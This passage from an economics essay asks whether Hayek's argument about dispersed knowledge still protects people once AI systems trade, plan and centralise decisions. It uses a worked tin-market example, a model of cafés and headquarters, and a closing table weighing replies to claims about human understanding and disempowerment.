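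Even among humans, the filter has never protected everyone equally. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years, partly because it improved the girls' chances of marriage, even though it crippled them. A rule can last if it benefits the people who decide whether to keep it, whatever it does to others. Anyone who expects humans to lose control of such decisions should worry that rules that harm humans could last in the same way.

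A Hayekian could answer that people still filter companies through what they buy, even when no people work in them. A company that sells bad bread will lose its customers, even if nobody can explain its recipe. This answer works well for bread, but less well when customers can't tell what harmed them, and not at all when the company's customers are other automated companies. So the argument from rules is most convincing for processes in which people still take part, if only as buyers who can go elsewhere.

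### Two new buyers of tin

Hayek's account of prices doesn't require the traders to be human. If a company's AI discovers an alloy that makes tin more valuable, the company can bid more for tin without explaining the alloy to anyone, which it may not be able to do. Other users of tin will respond to the higher price, just as the manager of the third workshop responded to a flood she had never heard of. A Hayekian might therefore say that prices coordinate whoever has the knowledge, including machines.

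The earlier example of four workshops competing for tin provides a test of this. The workshops valued a tonne at 30, 26, 22 and 18 thousand dollars, and the first three bought the month's three tonnes at a price of about 20. Suppose that two new buyers who supply AI operations arrive, prepared to bid 40 and 35, and that no mine floods.

The three tonnes now go to the buyers who bid 40, 35 and 30, and the price settles between 26 and 30. Of the four original workshops, only the solder-maker still gets any tin. The market has worked just as Hayek described, moving the tin to the highest-value users, to whom it is worth 105 in total instead of 78.

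This time it matters that users of tin don't know why it has become scarce. The manager who values it at 22 sees a higher price, as she would after a flood. The price doesn't show her or anyone else that two thirds of the tin no longer goes into goods people buy from the workshops. She could learn that from a newspaper or a trade report.

Whether people are worse off depends on what they own. The next table assumes a price of 28 after the new buyers arrive. A workshop's gain is what the tin is worth to it minus what it pays. The table omits the mines' costs because they are the same in both columns.

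| Thousands of dollars a month | Before, at a price of 20 | After, at a price of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the four original workshops | 18 | 2 |
| Revenue of the mines | 60 | 84 |
| Gain of the two new buyers | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 78 | 105 |

If people own only the workshops, they lose 16 of their 18. If they also own the mines, their total rises from 78 to 86, because the new buyers pay them more for the tin than the outbid workshops lose. If they own the new buyers too, or can tax them heavily enough, they can get most or all of the 105. People who lose their tin to machines may therefore still gain overall, but only if they own the machines' companies, receive part of those companies' income, or own something the companies have to pay for.

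Even in the favourable cases, some people may gain while others lose. The mine's owners earn 24 more, while the customers of the outbid workshops have to do without or pay more for a substitute. And if an automated company buys the mine and people spend the proceeds, they are left with the 2. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that even lasting ownership would probably not be enough, because the aristocracy owned much of the economy's capital when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost its dominant position.

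The example also shows that the argument from prices leaves out whose ends resources serve. In Hayek's definition of the economic problem, they are the ends of members of society. The workshops' bids reflect what customers want, and the bids of 40 and 35 may too, for example if the AI operations translate medical records for hospitals. But if the AI operations design equipment for other automated companies, which in turn supply others, there may be no person at the end whose wants the bids reflect. A market allocates tin without distinguishing between human ends and these others, and how much human ends count in it depends on how much money people have to bid with.

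Some of Hayek's admirers have a different objection to markets of machines. Mises Wire, a publication in the tradition of Ludwig von Mises, argues that when algorithms on both sides of a trade pursue goals fixed in advance, the market stops discovering what things are worth. Suppose a workshop's manager told her bidding program in March that a tonne of tin was worth 22. By June she could use cheap aluminium instead, so the tin is worth only 15 to her, but nobody has changed the program. The market will then efficiently allocate tin according to an out-of-date valuation. VoxEU quotes Hayek's description of competition as a "procedure for discovering facts", but competition cannot uncover the tin's new value to her while the program keeps using the old one.

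This is a good objection to careless delegation, but it doesn't apply to every automated market. A program could check the price of aluminium every morning, and its owner would have a reason to make sure it did. *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind*, which summarises a recent paper on AI agents, argues that these agents don't solve Hayek's knowledge problem but move it into the relationship between an agent and the person it acts for. The problem is then whether people can delegate "intelligibly and safely, at scale". This framing suits the workshop's program, because the manager is there to correct it. It may not suit the two new buyers, because there may be nobody in her position whose wishes the agent could get wrong.

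A Hayekian could win the argument about central planning without helping people very much. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, explain why decisions might remain dispersed in an economy where AI makes all of them. Signals take time to travel, so a machine on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program may do better next to the exchange than a continent away. Unforeseen situations would still arise, and someone or something would have to handle them locally. Hayek's reasons for leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot" would then support leaving them to a local machine instead.

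### Whether AI could help people understand more

The most hopeful form of the reply is that AI will help people understand more. A good enough explanation of the coffee company's allocation program would make the collective claim false for that step. Easily obtained explanations might also help each person understand more of the process, so that more people would understand both sides of a handover. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) puts this idea in economic terms and predicts that chatbots will lead people to make better decisions and to take on questions they would not previously have tried to answer.

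Hayek thought headquarters could not learn what local people know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that transformative AI, their term for AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do, will make this possible, so that decisions can move to the centre.

Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what her neighbourhood likes. The three parties then divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the three could have joined. A manager's share gives a weight of 1/3 to what her effort adds when all three work together, 1/6 to what it adds when she works with headquarters alone, and 1/2 to what it adds when she works by herself.

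Let *v* be what a little extra effort adds when she works with headquarters and the two of them have only her café. By herself, she could achieve a fraction *α* of that. If headquarters can direct both cafés together, the same effort adds *λv*, where *λ* is at least 1 and measures the benefit of coordination. The term with the weight of 1/3 is the same whoever owns the cafés, so the comparison depends on the other two:

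- If she owns her café, they come to *v*/6 + *αv*/2.
- If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to work with by herself, and they come to *λv*/6.

Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make an effort if *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. If she could achieve a fifth as much by herself (*α* = 0.2), coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership may be better overall even below that level.

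Hayek's argument corresponds to the case in which the manager's knowledge can't leave her head. Even if headquarters owns the other café, it can't use that café while working with her alone, because it lacks the other manager's knowledge. The coordination benefit therefore disappears from her incentives, so *λv*/6 falls back to *v*/6 and she always has more reason to make an effort if she owns her café. Once AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, the benefit returns and may be large enough to outweigh her independence.

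Headquarters may also be able to process information from only *K* of the *N* cafés, in which case the condition becomes *λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]. With 100 cafés, *α* = 0.2, and a headquarters that can process 20 of them, *λ* must exceed about 6. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. The model assumes, rather generously, that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same amount whichever cafés headquarters combines.

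Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples from long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake, when to call in more staff, and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that it had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers began deciding what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share in US retail has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

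The two companies are better evidence than the market share, because a large chain may still let its store managers decide a good deal, and retail could have become concentrated for reasons that have little to do with information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim only that the trend is consistent with their model. Some Hayekians answer that complete central planning will remain impossible, but as one reader commented on a Cosmos Institute essay, that would still leave room for much more centralisation than exists now.

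Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that knowledge can also travel from headquarters to local managers. He argues that in many franchises, headquarters has most of the hard-to-explain knowledge, such as knowledge of marketing and suppliers, while the local manager follows a manual. AI could give her some of that knowledge, and she might then run an independent café. A restaurant owner could use AI to forecast demand and analyse her customers in ways that only large companies could afford before. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely and quickly, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He also doubts that a model of a firm can support large conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

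Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards, but think the benefits of coordination will favour the centre when businesses depend heavily on one another. The two effects could easily occur in different industries. A hairdresser who gets good advice on her accounts may leave a chain, while a supermarket manager may lose what little say he still has over his shelves. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek's essay as a case for decentralisation in general, not only for markets. On that reading, which effect is larger should interest Hayek's followers at least as much as whether AI can replace the price system.

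Neither outcome guarantees that people will understand more. Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a better forecast, but she may be no better able to explain why it works or what would change if a nearby factory closed. At Mrs. Fields, the system's designers could presumably explain its instructions, so people kept their pooled understanding, though fewer of them shared it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect AI to produce "machine-native knowledge", patterns that no human could feasibly list, in areas from protein structures to trading within millionths of a second. People might still learn to explain some of these patterns in general terms, but while AI explains existing steps to people, it will also add steps that nobody can explain yet.

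When knowledge spreads easily, people can also become less necessary. Hayek wrote that almost everyone has some advantage over everyone else because of what he alone knows, and that others can use this knowledge only if he makes the decision or actively cooperates. He was arguing against planners, but he also gave a reason why an economy needs people. Headquarters has to keep the café manager reasonably happy if only she knows what the neighbourhood likes, but not if the same information is in a database. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to lose bargaining power in this way and to have less reason to acquire skills.

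This could happen even if knowledge spreads to ordinary people rather than to headquarters. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* predicts that chatbots will reduce the advantages people have over one another because of what they know. Suppose ten people in a city can repair a certain machine, and a chatbot teaches another thousand to do it. The city's pooled understanding is now much safer, because nine of the original ten could retire without much harm. But a strike by those ten would now have little effect. The thousand could still strike together effectively, unless a robot could also do the repair.

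People may keep one kind of knowledge that is hard for machines to acquire. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that what people want is itself a form of knowledge, and that predictions of it are less accurate for people with unusual tastes. Each of us may remain the best authority on our own ends, as Hayek thought. That gives a person influence if a company wants her money or a politician wants her vote. Otherwise, she may never be asked what she wants.

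### The replies and the claims

In the table, a form of the reply answers a claim if it shows that the claim is false or that the claim, even if true, gives no reason to expect harm.

| Form of the reply | Individual claim | Collective claim | Absence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ever understood the economy | Answered. Economies have served people well although no one person understood them. | Untouched. Hayek's examples have somebody on the spot who knows the relevant facts. | Untouched. His examples are full of people who work, decide and buy. |
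| We rely on rules that nobody understands | Answered. People can benefit from a rule without being able to explain it. | Partly answered. Such rules can work well, but usually after a long trial on the people who used them. | Untouched. The trial may not protect people who are neither users nor customers. |
| Prices coordinate machines too | Answered. Buyers of tin need to know its price, not who else wants it. | Partly answered. A market can use what an unexplained model knows, but its prices don't show whether people benefit. | Partly answered. People can gain from machines' trade if they own or tax part of it, but others may be outbid. |
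| AI will help people understand more | Partly answered. A person could understand more steps, though hardly all of them. | Partly answered. AI could explain some steps to people while adding others that nobody can explain. | Untouched. Understanding a process does not make anyone necessary to it. |
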